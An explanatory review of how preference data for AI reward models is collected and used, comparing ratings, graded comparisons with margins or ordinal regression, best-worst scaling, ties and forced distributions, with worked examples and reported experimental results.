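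Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that the labels 1 to 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, because only their order carries information. Suppose response A gets a 2 and a 5 from two raters, while response B gets two 4s. With the usual numbers, B wins by 4 to 3.5. With the alternative numbers, A wins by 21.5 to 16, although the raters' answers are the same. Whether this matters depends on how developers use the ratings:

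| Use of ratings | Needs equal steps? |
|---|---|
| Sorting responses by one rater's scores | No |
| Blocking responses that a rater scored below 3 | No |
| Counting how many raters gave a 1 or 2 | No |
| Averaging scores or minimizing squared error | Yes |
| Adding scores for different attributes | Yes |
| Using scores as rewards in reinforcement learning | Yes |

Researchers often assume equal steps between ratings anyway. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data made this assumption.

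They recommend ordinal regression instead, which estimates the steps from the data. It assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and that their answer changes whenever it crosses a cutpoint. If 10% of ratings are 1s and 15% are 2s, and perceived quality follows a normal curve, the first two cutpoints lie at −1.28 and −0.67. Thurstone's method turns vote shares into distances in much the same way, and its result also depends on the assumed curve. Ordinal regression also assumes that all raters share the same cutpoints, unless the model corrects for individual habits. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to graded comparisons.

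Peng and colleagues used a form of ordinal regression for their four satisfaction levels. Their model estimates the probability that a response belongs above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and training doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced. But to produce a single reward, they add 1 to the sum of the three probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7. Each step can contribute at most one point, so the steps count equally in the final score. A developer could give the lowest step more weight to penalize the worst responses more heavily, but couldn't tell from the ratings how much to add.

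## The case for asking how much better one response is

Graded comparisons let raters show how much an issue matters to them. The two people who think the fasting plan could kill someone can rate the safer version "much better", while the eight who find the plan slightly more useful rate it "slightly better".

### Agreement is not importance

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the most developed argument for asking people how much better one response is. It describes two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone would pick the better response in both pairs, so both vote shares are close to 100%, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both improvements the same large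 reward gap. This happens because the vote share depends on how easily people can tell which response is better, and both differences are easy to spot.

The fasting plan caused trouble because raters disagreed about it, but even when raters agree on every pair, their choices don't record how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single set of preferences, the developer's, and ask which of several models is best overall. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B is better by only 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 in total.

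### Why order can't settle a trade-off

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always find the most preferred model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model A writes a better poem, model B gives a better medical answer, and two developers value these advantages differently:

| | A's advantage on the poem | B's advantage on the medical answer | Better model overall |
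|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 3 | 1 | A |
| Second developer | 3 | 100 | B |

Both developers prefer A's poem and B's medical answer, so they give identical comparisons, no matter how many they provide. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. This applies to every method that learns only from choices, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

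The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. If one of the available models is at least as good as the others on every prompt, knowing the order of responses is enough to find it. To check whether real training involves trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be training noise rather than a real conflict between prompts.

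A developer could also supply the missing weights by hand, for instance by counting every medical comparison ten times. These weights are still cardinal information, but they reflect the developer's view of whole topics rather than what raters saw in particular responses.

### Putting a price on the difference

To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a technique from economics called willingness to pay. Raters chose the better response and stated the most they would spend to get it instead of the other one. The training loss is the squared difference between this amount, w, and the reward gap:

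(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − w)²

If a rater would pay $5 and the current gap is 2, the loss is 9. The loss falls to zero at a gap of 5 and rises beyond it, so training no longer pushes the typo and the medical error toward the same gap. Dollar amounts are also evenly spaced, unlike the grades on a rating scale, so $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the best model if the data cover every prompt and pair, the amounts are accurate, and an extra dollar always has the same value to the person paying.

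Ratings of how much better one response is, like plain comparisons, don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. This doesn't affect the choice between models, since they all answer the same prompts, but blocking every response below a fixed score would still require some absolute judgments.

The dataset contains over 25,000 items from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, each a prompt with two responses. The five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They said that stating how much better one response was made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. Only one rater judged each training item. When several raters judged the same small set, they agreed about 67% of the time.

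Raters differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's answers. This assumes that all the raters saw a similar mix of trivial and important differences and cared about them equally on the whole. The raters didn't actually pay, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research in which stated and real payments were fairly similar. Dividing would also correct for a rater who exaggerated every amount by the same factor, but it wouldn't help if people exaggerated more on worthy subjects such as health.

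Whitfill and Slocum tested the labels by training one model on the amounts raters offered and another on their choices alone, then using each to predict the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error, so the amounts contain a predictable signal that the choices lack. But the test favored that model because it used the same kind of label as the model's training. The signal also doesn't necessarily reflect importance. If raters habitually offered more for longer answers, a model could learn that too.

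Another experiment came closer to the original question. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on amounts selected a preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the amounts led to a preferred model 91.7% of the time and the choices 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the rater liked them equally.)

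Whitfill and Slocum also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 in both ways. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sort the differences between responses into substance and style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
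| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, because the model trained on amounts lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But the effects are small, and both models were close to guessing on most measures. The results varied with a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, the model trained on amounts ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly and the model trained on choices ordered 50.0% correctly. With a tighter limit, both ordered 34.0% correctly. When pairs were weighted by stated amount, the model trained on amounts scored higher at all three settings, by 3.9 to 28.4 points.

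The benefit was much larger in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact reward gap between the two responses in each pair. Training on these gaps produced a mean reward 50% higher than training on choices, and 2,000 steps on gaps achieved more than 14,000 steps on choices. The labels contained no human error, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on what strength labels could add.

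### From amounts to grades

Most datasets with strength labels use a few verbal grades. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining many people's preferences, argues that reporting exact values is mentally demanding and that saying "strong" or "weak" is often easier. It counts a preference as strong when the gap in value between two responses exceeds some threshold. For each pair, a developer then learns what share of people prefer a response and what share strongly prefer it.

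Grades limit how much a strong objection can count. In the fasting example, eight raters value the plan without warnings 1 point above the safer plan, and two value it 25 points below. If they state those amounts, the average is (8 × 1 − 2 × 25) / 10 = −4.2, and the safer plan wins. If they use grades from 1 to 3, the eight give a 1 for the plan without warnings and the two give a 3 against it. The average is then (8 × 1 − 2 × 3) / 10 = 0.2, and the plan without warnings wins. If one of the eight switched to a 3 against it, the average would be −0.2 and the safer plan would win. The cap also protects against raters who exaggerate, because nobody's vote can count more than three times as much as another's.

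### Four ways to use a grade in training

The best-known method comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Its raters chose between four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap before computing the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

One version of the loss subtracted a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the gap between the two responses' scores, depending on which of four grades the rater gave. Suppose the gap is currently 2. Without a margin, the loss is −ln σ(2), or 0.13, so training on this pair changes the model little. If the rater gave the top grade, the loss becomes −ln σ(2 − 3), or 1.31, and it won't fall to 0.13 until the gap reaches 5.

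*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares the margin with three other methods. The scaled loss, used in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies the plain loss by the grade, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Soft labels turn the grade into a probability. The top grade might mean that 95% of raters would choose the preferred response and 5% the other. The last method, ordinal regression, uses thresholds to divide the reward gap, as the rater perceives it, into grades. The network learns these thresholds along with the rewards, whereas developers have to set margins, multipliers and probabilities by hand.

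The table shows how each loss affects a pair with the top grade and a gap of 2. The pull is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training widens the gap at that point.

| Loss | Value at a gap of 2 | Pull toward a wider gap | Gap where the pull ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.13 | 0.12 | None |
| Margin of 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 | None |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 | None |
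| Soft label of 95% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal regression, top threshold at 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 | None |

For the top grade, ordinal regression is the same as a margin loss with a learned margin. The methods differ more on lower grades. Suppose the thresholds for the three grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the rater answers "slightly better" when the reward gap is 2. Ordinal regression gives that answer a 20% probability, so the loss is 1.63, and training pulls the gap down toward 1, the middle of the range for that grade. A margin loss with a margin of 1 would be 0.31 and would still push the gap up.

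In the spelling example, if every rater grades the correction "slightly better", margin and scaled losses will keep widening its reward gap, only more slowly than for the medical correction. Soft labels and ordinal regression put an upper limit on the gap. With soft labels, the developer sets that limit in advance by choosing the label. A label of 75% leads to a gap of 1.10, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 75% at that gap.

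### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*Llama 2* reports that the margin could improve the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose responses were clearly different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta removed the margin because the improvements diminished as the data grew, but it gives no measurements. One possible reason is that a model trained on more data can learn more about each pair from similar pairs, so the grade adds less information.

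Meta still used strength ratings for Llama 3, however. Raters chose between four grades, and the developers kept only pairs with the top two, discarding those where one response was slightly or marginally better. After that filter, using margins of 3 and 2 would have done little to distinguish the remaining pairs. Llama 3 therefore suggests that a simple filter can provide much of the benefit of strength labels, and it isn't strong evidence that the labels are useless.

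The results for Llama 2's reward models show why Meta might distrust close pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters on new comparisons of the kind it was built to score.

| Grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

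Raters also agreed with one another more often on the clearly different pairs. Sun and colleagues instead advise comparing responses of similar quality, but this works only if raters can judge close pairs reliably or several raters judge each pair. Filtering removes pairs with trivial differences but treats all the remaining pairs as equally important, so an irritating answer and a lethal one can both count as "significantly worse".

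Lambert notes that using the strength of a preference has improved some reward models but never became standard practice. Having people label how strong their preferences are also costs money. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) therefore sets margins automatically from the reward model's own confidence, and reports better accuracy. But that confidence comes from the same choices between responses, so by Whitfill and Slocum's argument it can't be used to tell which improvements matter most.

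### How well learned thresholds work

The researchers behind *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets with graded comparisons. They tested the results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test of the same kind. Averaging their scores over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
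| Ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

These figures are for the best version of ordinal regression, which uses the same thresholds whichever response wins. It ranked first in seven of the twelve tests. On RewardBench, it was 4.1 points ahead of the best alternative in one combination and 3.9 points behind in another, and each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence only weakly favors learned thresholds.

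The evidence is stronger for predicting the grades themselves, which had seven levels from "much worse" to "much better". On 448 held-out pairs, ordinal regression predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. A random guess would be exactly right about 14% of the time. For the other losses, the researchers fitted thresholds to the reward gaps after training. The best of these models predicted 16.1% of grades exactly and 48.7% within one level. So the choice of loss affects how well a model's reward gaps reflect the grades, even when benchmark scores are similar.

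Part of this difference may come from the test's design. The researchers fitted the later thresholds to pairs from the reward models' training data, where the gaps could be unusually wide. With the margin loss, accuracy within one level fell from 77.8% on those pairs to 48.7% on new ones. With ordinal regression, it fell from 95.7% to 72.5%.

Little of this shows up on standard benchmarks, because they check only the order of two responses. In one experiment, the researchers randomly moved every grade in the training data one level up or down, so that a "slightly better" became either a tie or a "better". The average RewardBench score hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 84.6%. When they instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preferred response, the score fell to 75.7%. A developer who relied on this benchmark alone would have little reason to pay for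 accurate grades.

### Smaller errors or a smaller scale?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also measures the size of reward models' errors. When a model scores the worse response in a pair higher, the error margin is the difference between the two scores. Compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model, ordinal regression cut the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the mean error margin from 3.83 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that the remaining mistakes are mostly low-confidence ones on ambiguous pairs.

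The fall in the number of errors is real for these two models, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can't change which response scores higher. The fall in the error margin is harder to interpret, because that multiplication does change the margin. A model with reward gaps of 8 and error margins of 4 behaves the same as one with gaps of 1 and margins of 0.5 if the developer rescales the rewards.

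Ordinal regression compresses the scale by design. Without a restriction, a model that places every training pair in the correct range can keep lowering its loss by repeatedly doubling all its rewards and thresholds together. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. In related runs, rewards on new data stayed between about −2 and 2. The plain model had no such penalty, so it could always lower its loss by widening the gaps on pairs it already got right.

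The worst errors suggest that scale explains much of the difference. The plain model's largest error margins were around 20, or 5.2 times its mean, and those of ordinal regression were around 2.5, or 5.0 times its mean, a pattern that simple rescaling would produce. Dividing each model's error margins by its typical gap on the pairs it gets right would settle the question, but the researchers don't report that gap. The comparison also leaves out the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Developers often standardize rewards before using them in reinforcement learning, as Meta did for Llama 2, which would remove any advantage that came from scale alone.

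*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that avoids the problem: the correlation, across many pairs, between the size of the true gap and the size of the predicted gap. A score of 1 means the predicted gaps are perfectly proportional to the true gaps, and multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the score. However, the measure requires the true values, which are generally available only in simulations.

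### Inferring strength from other signals

ResponseRank is a training method for signals that indicate the strength of a preference without measuring it. For example, people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others. The method therefore sorts comparisons by strength only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, such as the answers of one rater. It then trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of the two responses when the preference is stronger, without specifying how much wider.

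If a rater answers one comparison quickly and a second slowly, the loss is based on the probability of ranking the first reward gap above the second and both above zero. If the model predicts a gap of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, the loss is 0.72. If it predicts 1 and 2, the loss is 1.53, even though it still scores the preferred response higher in both comparisons. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the same as Bradley–Terry's, so developers can mix data with and without strength signals.

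In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank recovered the sizes of the gaps better than Bradley–Terry did and matched its performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers compared each pair of chatbot responses:

- Agreement between the four raters raised the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. It also reached the same score as Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs.
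- Stated strength, a choice between "slight" and "clear", raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response time worked poorly, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in categories and reasons while the clock was running.

Agreement helps on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can identify the best response, because it shows which verdicts to trust. A model can learn to ignore doubtful labels and still give the typo and the medical error the same reward gap, since everyone would agree about the typo too. The result is therefore compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's argument. Some of the improvement may not depend on the signal used to rank comparisons. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons at random, accuracy on new MultiPref pairs still rose above that of the main Bradley–Terry model, probably because the ranking loss reduces overfitting.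 On RewardBench 2, though, only informative signals helped.

### How reliable strength labels are

Kaufmann and colleagues give two likely reasons for the weak result with stated strength: one answer was much more common than the other, which left fewer useful rankings, and people's reports of how strongly they prefer a response are noisy.

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides direct evidence on the noise. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used personal details from their past conversations. Participants could rate either answer as slightly or much better, or the two as about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

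| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both grades | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers used only the "much better" answers to train and test their reward model because they judged the "slightly better" ones too inconsistent. This left 291 pairs. Meta applied the same filter to Llama 3 on a much larger scale. With so few repeats, the 15-point difference could be due to chance, though it fits the Llama 2 results. The retest also counted only whether people chose the same side. A participant who went from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as consistent, so the study doesn't show how stable the grades are. Even for their strongest preferences, participants did not choose the same side again about a quarter of the time, which limits what any reward model could learn from one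 rater's answer.

Part of the difficulty is that "much better" has no fixed meaning. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, study another way to express strength, taken from research on decision-making. People rank a few options and put blank cards between them to show the size of each gap. Two blank cards between A and B and none between B and C would mean that A is three steps above B and B is one step above C. Their statistical model uses thresholds, as ordinal regression does, to learn how a person translates strength into cards, and it allows for inconsistent answers. In simulations across 768 configurations, adding the cards significantly improved accuracy over using the order alone. The decision-makers were also simulated, so these results don't show whether real people place the cards consistently enough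 to get the same benefit.

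## The case for making raters spread their answers out

Ratings and graded comparisons let raters give most items the same answer, and forced-spread designs prevent this. Advocates argue that raters who are allowed a neutral answer will choose it whenever a decision is hard, so small differences they noticed go unrecorded. *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out the tie option for a similar reason.

### From banning ties to fixing the scores

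The table lists the main designs from the least to the most restrictive.

| Design | What the rater does | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison without a tie | Picks the better of two responses | 1 of 1 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of four | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking | Puts all four in order | 6 of 6 |
| Fixed distribution | Sorts a whole collection into piles of set sizes | Every pair in different piles |

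The best-known fixed distribution is the Q-sort, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s. A rater might have to sort nine responses into piles of one, two, three, two and one, scored from 1 to 5. A Q-sort is looser than a full ranking in that it allows ties, but it also fixes how many responses get each score, so a rater who thinks all nine are lethal must still give one of them a 5. Touchstone Research's *Measuring Attribute Importance*, a guide for market researchers, lists the Q-sort alongside ratings and paired comparisons.

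### Best-worst scaling step by step

In best-worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, a rater picks the best and worst options from a set. If a rater picks A as the best of the four responses to the sleeping-pill question and D as the worst, this implies that A is better than B, C and D, and that B and C are better than D. The two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C.

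Each item appears in several different sets of four, and several raters usually judge each set. The standard score is a simple count:

score = share of judgments that pick the item as best − share that pick it as worst

If 48 judgments include an item, and raters pick it as best 30 times and as worst 6 times, its score is (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scoring 3,207 items this way takes about 5,000 to 6,400 sets, while comparing every possible pair would take more than five million judgments.

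### Does forcing a choice make answers more reliable?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the method directly with ratings by collecting judgments of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty crowdworkers rated each term from −4 to 4, and ten judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so each format had about 64,000 answers. They repeatedly split the answers into random halves, calculated scores from each half and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

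| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.95 with only 30% as many answers as rating scales needed, but each answer means reading four items and making two choices. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) studied workplace bias in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*. They estimated that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories, a figure Han and colleagues cite, and warned that the method may be impractical in industry. If the same ratio applied to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, best-worst scaling would take 35% more time than the ratings, even with 30% as many answers. The correlations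 also measure only whether the results are repeatable, and two groups of raters can agree because they share a bias.

Han and colleagues tested whether sliders, a cheaper format, could produce results similar to those of best-worst scaling. They used repeated rounds of best-worst scaling to sort Amazon reviews into 27 ordered groups and treated this order as the standard. Slider ratings came close enough that they recommend the slider for large collections. A model trained on 4,000 slider annotations produced a ranking that correlated at 0.73 with the best-worst order. *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions* (Burton et al., 2019) found that best-worst scores and Likert ratings of faces correlated almost perfectly at the group level.

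Forcing a choice seems to help most when the items are similar. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge how faithful AI-written summaries were to news articles. The same four models summarized each article in two collections of 100 articles. Most summaries in one collection were accurate and received a 4 or 5 out of 5, while quality varied much more in the other. The table shows how closely the models' scores from one half of the answers correlated with their scores from the other half.

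| Format | Similar summaries | Varied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with a graded gap | 0.92 | 0.93 |

When quality varied, raters spread their answers out without being forced to. For the version in the last row, they also graded the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, which improved reliability in both collections. These correlations are rough because they cover only four models. Agreement on individual summaries never exceeded 0.31 in any format, where 1 is perfect agreement.

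### Scoring offensive comments

Someone who has just read several vicious comments may no longer find a merely rude one offensive. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ruddit* that best-worst scaling greatly reduces this problem, because even a desensitized rater can tell which of two comments is worse. They had 725 crowdworkers judge 6,000 Reddit comments in sets of four, picking the most and least offensive comment in each set. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set. When the answers were split into two halves, the scores from each half had a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show that the method prevents desensitization, since raters who have all become desensitized could still agree with one another.

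Ruddit's scores run from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive), and Hada and colleagues found that comments scoring near zero were mostly neutral. But the method doesn't guarantee this. Every answer adds one point to one comment and subtracts one from another, so if all comments appear equally often, the average score is always zero, even in a collection containing only death threats. The mildest of those threats could score close to −1.

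The researchers suggest that moderators could set different thresholds for different uses, but moderators can't work out where a threshold should go from the scores alone. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (2021) describes the same problem in marketing, where a firm that scores its slogans this way learns which ones people prefer, but not whether any are acceptable.

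### Invented and hidden differences

Suppose one group of four responses has harm levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all practically harmless, and another has levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9, where 9 is lethal. A rater who perceives these levels perfectly must give the same answers for both groups, whether the task is to compare pairs, rank all four, pick the most and least harmful, or sort the responses into piles of fixed sizes. If a higher score means more harm, best-worst scaling gives both groups scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1. These scores exaggerate the differences among the harmless responses and don't show how much worse the lethal one is.

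Real raters make mistakes, and these can reveal some of the missing information. Suppose the chance that a rater picks a response as the most harmful is proportional to e^harm, and the chance of picking it as the least harmful is proportional to e^(−harm). This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two items to four. With many such raters, the average scores become:

| Harm levels | One perfectly accurate rater | Average of many fallible raters |
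|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.02, 0.07 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −0.95, −0.04, 0.04, 0.95 |

Averaging removes most of the invented spread. But the responses with harm levels of 3 and 6 still get nearly the same score, because raters rarely pick either as an extreme. Putting them in other sets would help separate their scores. Once raters agree on every choice, though, greater differences in harm no longer change the scores.

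Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, found that raters agreed more about which of two terms was more positive when the terms' scores were further apart. Raters reliably told terms apart once their scores differed by about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of this pattern is expected, because the scores were calculated from the same choices. Those scores also required ten raters per set of terms, whereas reward-model datasets often have one judgment per pair.

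### What happens when ties are allowed

When two responses are close, a forced choice between them is partly random. Suppose that when ties are banned, 80% of raters pick response A and 20% pick response B. Under the model in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), allowing ties could instead produce 60% "A is better" and 40% "equal". If these labels count as 1 for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for B, the average is 0.8 in both cases, but allowing ties cuts the variance from 0.16 to 0.06, so the reward model learns from less noisy labels.

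To train on a tie, Liu and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry losses for the two possible winners. The averaged loss is 1.13 at a reward gap of 2 and lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

The researchers labeled the same pairs with and without ties and trained two small open models on the results. Allowing ties raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. In another experiment, they kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties.

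| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but results on RewardBench were uneven. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

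Ties had a larger effect on the models' confidence. Without them, the average loss on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. A model that gave every response the same score would have done better, with a loss of 0.69. The models usually chose the right response, but their reward gaps implied far too much confidence on close calls and on the pairs they got wrong. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma.

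A larger reward model labeled all the pairs and was more likely to label close ones as ties. A person might instead choose "equal" out of fatigue or reluctance to decide. If many raters did this for a pair on which 80% of people prefer A, the average label would move toward 0.5, and the reward model would learn too small a gap between the two responses. The experiments show that accurate ties are useful, but they don't test the inaccurate ties that worry advocates of forced choices. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modeling ties but had no preference data with ties labeled by people.

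The effect of tied pairs also depends on the training method. In translation and summarization experiments, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding them to ordinary DPO made the models worse, while versions with a separate probability for ties avoided the problem. One such formula can be set so that two responses with equal rewards have a one-third chance each of a win, a loss and a tie. With the same setting, a reward gap of 2 gives the better response a 79% chance of winning and a 15% chance of tying. Liu and colleagues consider a separate tie probability unnecessarily complicated, because a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will declare a tie.

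### What best-worst pairs teach a reward model

Some reward-model datasets already use a form of best-worst selection. Developers generate several responses to a prompt, keep the best and worst as a pair, and discard the rest. Lambert says UltraFeedback instead pairs the best response with a random lower-scoring one.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which rewards such data teach. In their simplest case, the chosen response is the best of N, and the developer draws the rejected response separately from the same source. If each individual response is rare, the reward gap is approximately:

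r(A) − r(B) = (N − 1) × ln(F(A) / F(B))

Here F is the share of the source's responses that are no better than the one in question. Suppose N is 4, a rude response is at the 30th percentile and a lethal one is at the 10th. The reward gap between them is 3 × ln(3), or 3.3. If the developer changes the mix of responses so that the rude one falls to the 12th percentile, the gap shrinks to 0.5, although neither response has changed. The gap therefore depends on how many responses fall between the two, and doesn't directly measure how much more harmful the lethal one is.

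This formula is only approximate when both responses come from the same set of N, but the approximation improves as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using the effect deliberately, by generating more responses that fall between the ones a reward model most needs to distinguish. In a test on safety data with best-versus-random pairs, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The test measured only whether the model put responses in the right order.

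Choosing from larger sets also requires fewer labels. In an experiment with an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs from sets of 16 led to the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from sets of two, though they required twice as many generated responses. When there were few pairs, pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one. But larger sets produce fewer comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs that each matched the best response with a randomly drawn one, sets of two beat sets of eight by up to 10 percentage points.

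Developers can also train language models directly on choices among several responses and on rankings of the top few, as Tang and Feng (2025) describe in *Beyond Pairwise*. This keeps more of the ranking than pairwise comparisons do, but it still leaves out how much better raters think one response is than another.

### Fixed distributions remain untested

A brief search of preprints found no study that trained a reward model on Q-sorts or other fixed distributions. Direct evidence for best-worst scaling comes mainly from annotation, where it produced repeatable scores for words, summaries and comments. The claim that quotas would improve reward models is therefore a conjecture.

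Quotas would stop ratings from piling up at one end of the scale, but the quota scores would become the training targets. If all nine responses in a batch were equally harmless, different raters would put different ones at the extremes, and every response would average about 3. The same would happen with nine equally lethal responses, so to tell the two batches apart, the developer would also need to ask whether each response was acceptable.

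## Do ratings and comparisons reveal the same preferences?

Collecting both comparisons and ratings makes sense only if they agree. Someone who scores response A above response B should also pick A when shown both side by side. Research on gambling suggests that people aren't always this consistent.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize (for example, a 90% chance of $4 against a 25% chance of $15). People who chose the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, so the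 bid depends mostly on the prize. A choice has no such starting point, and the prize influences it less. Experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals.

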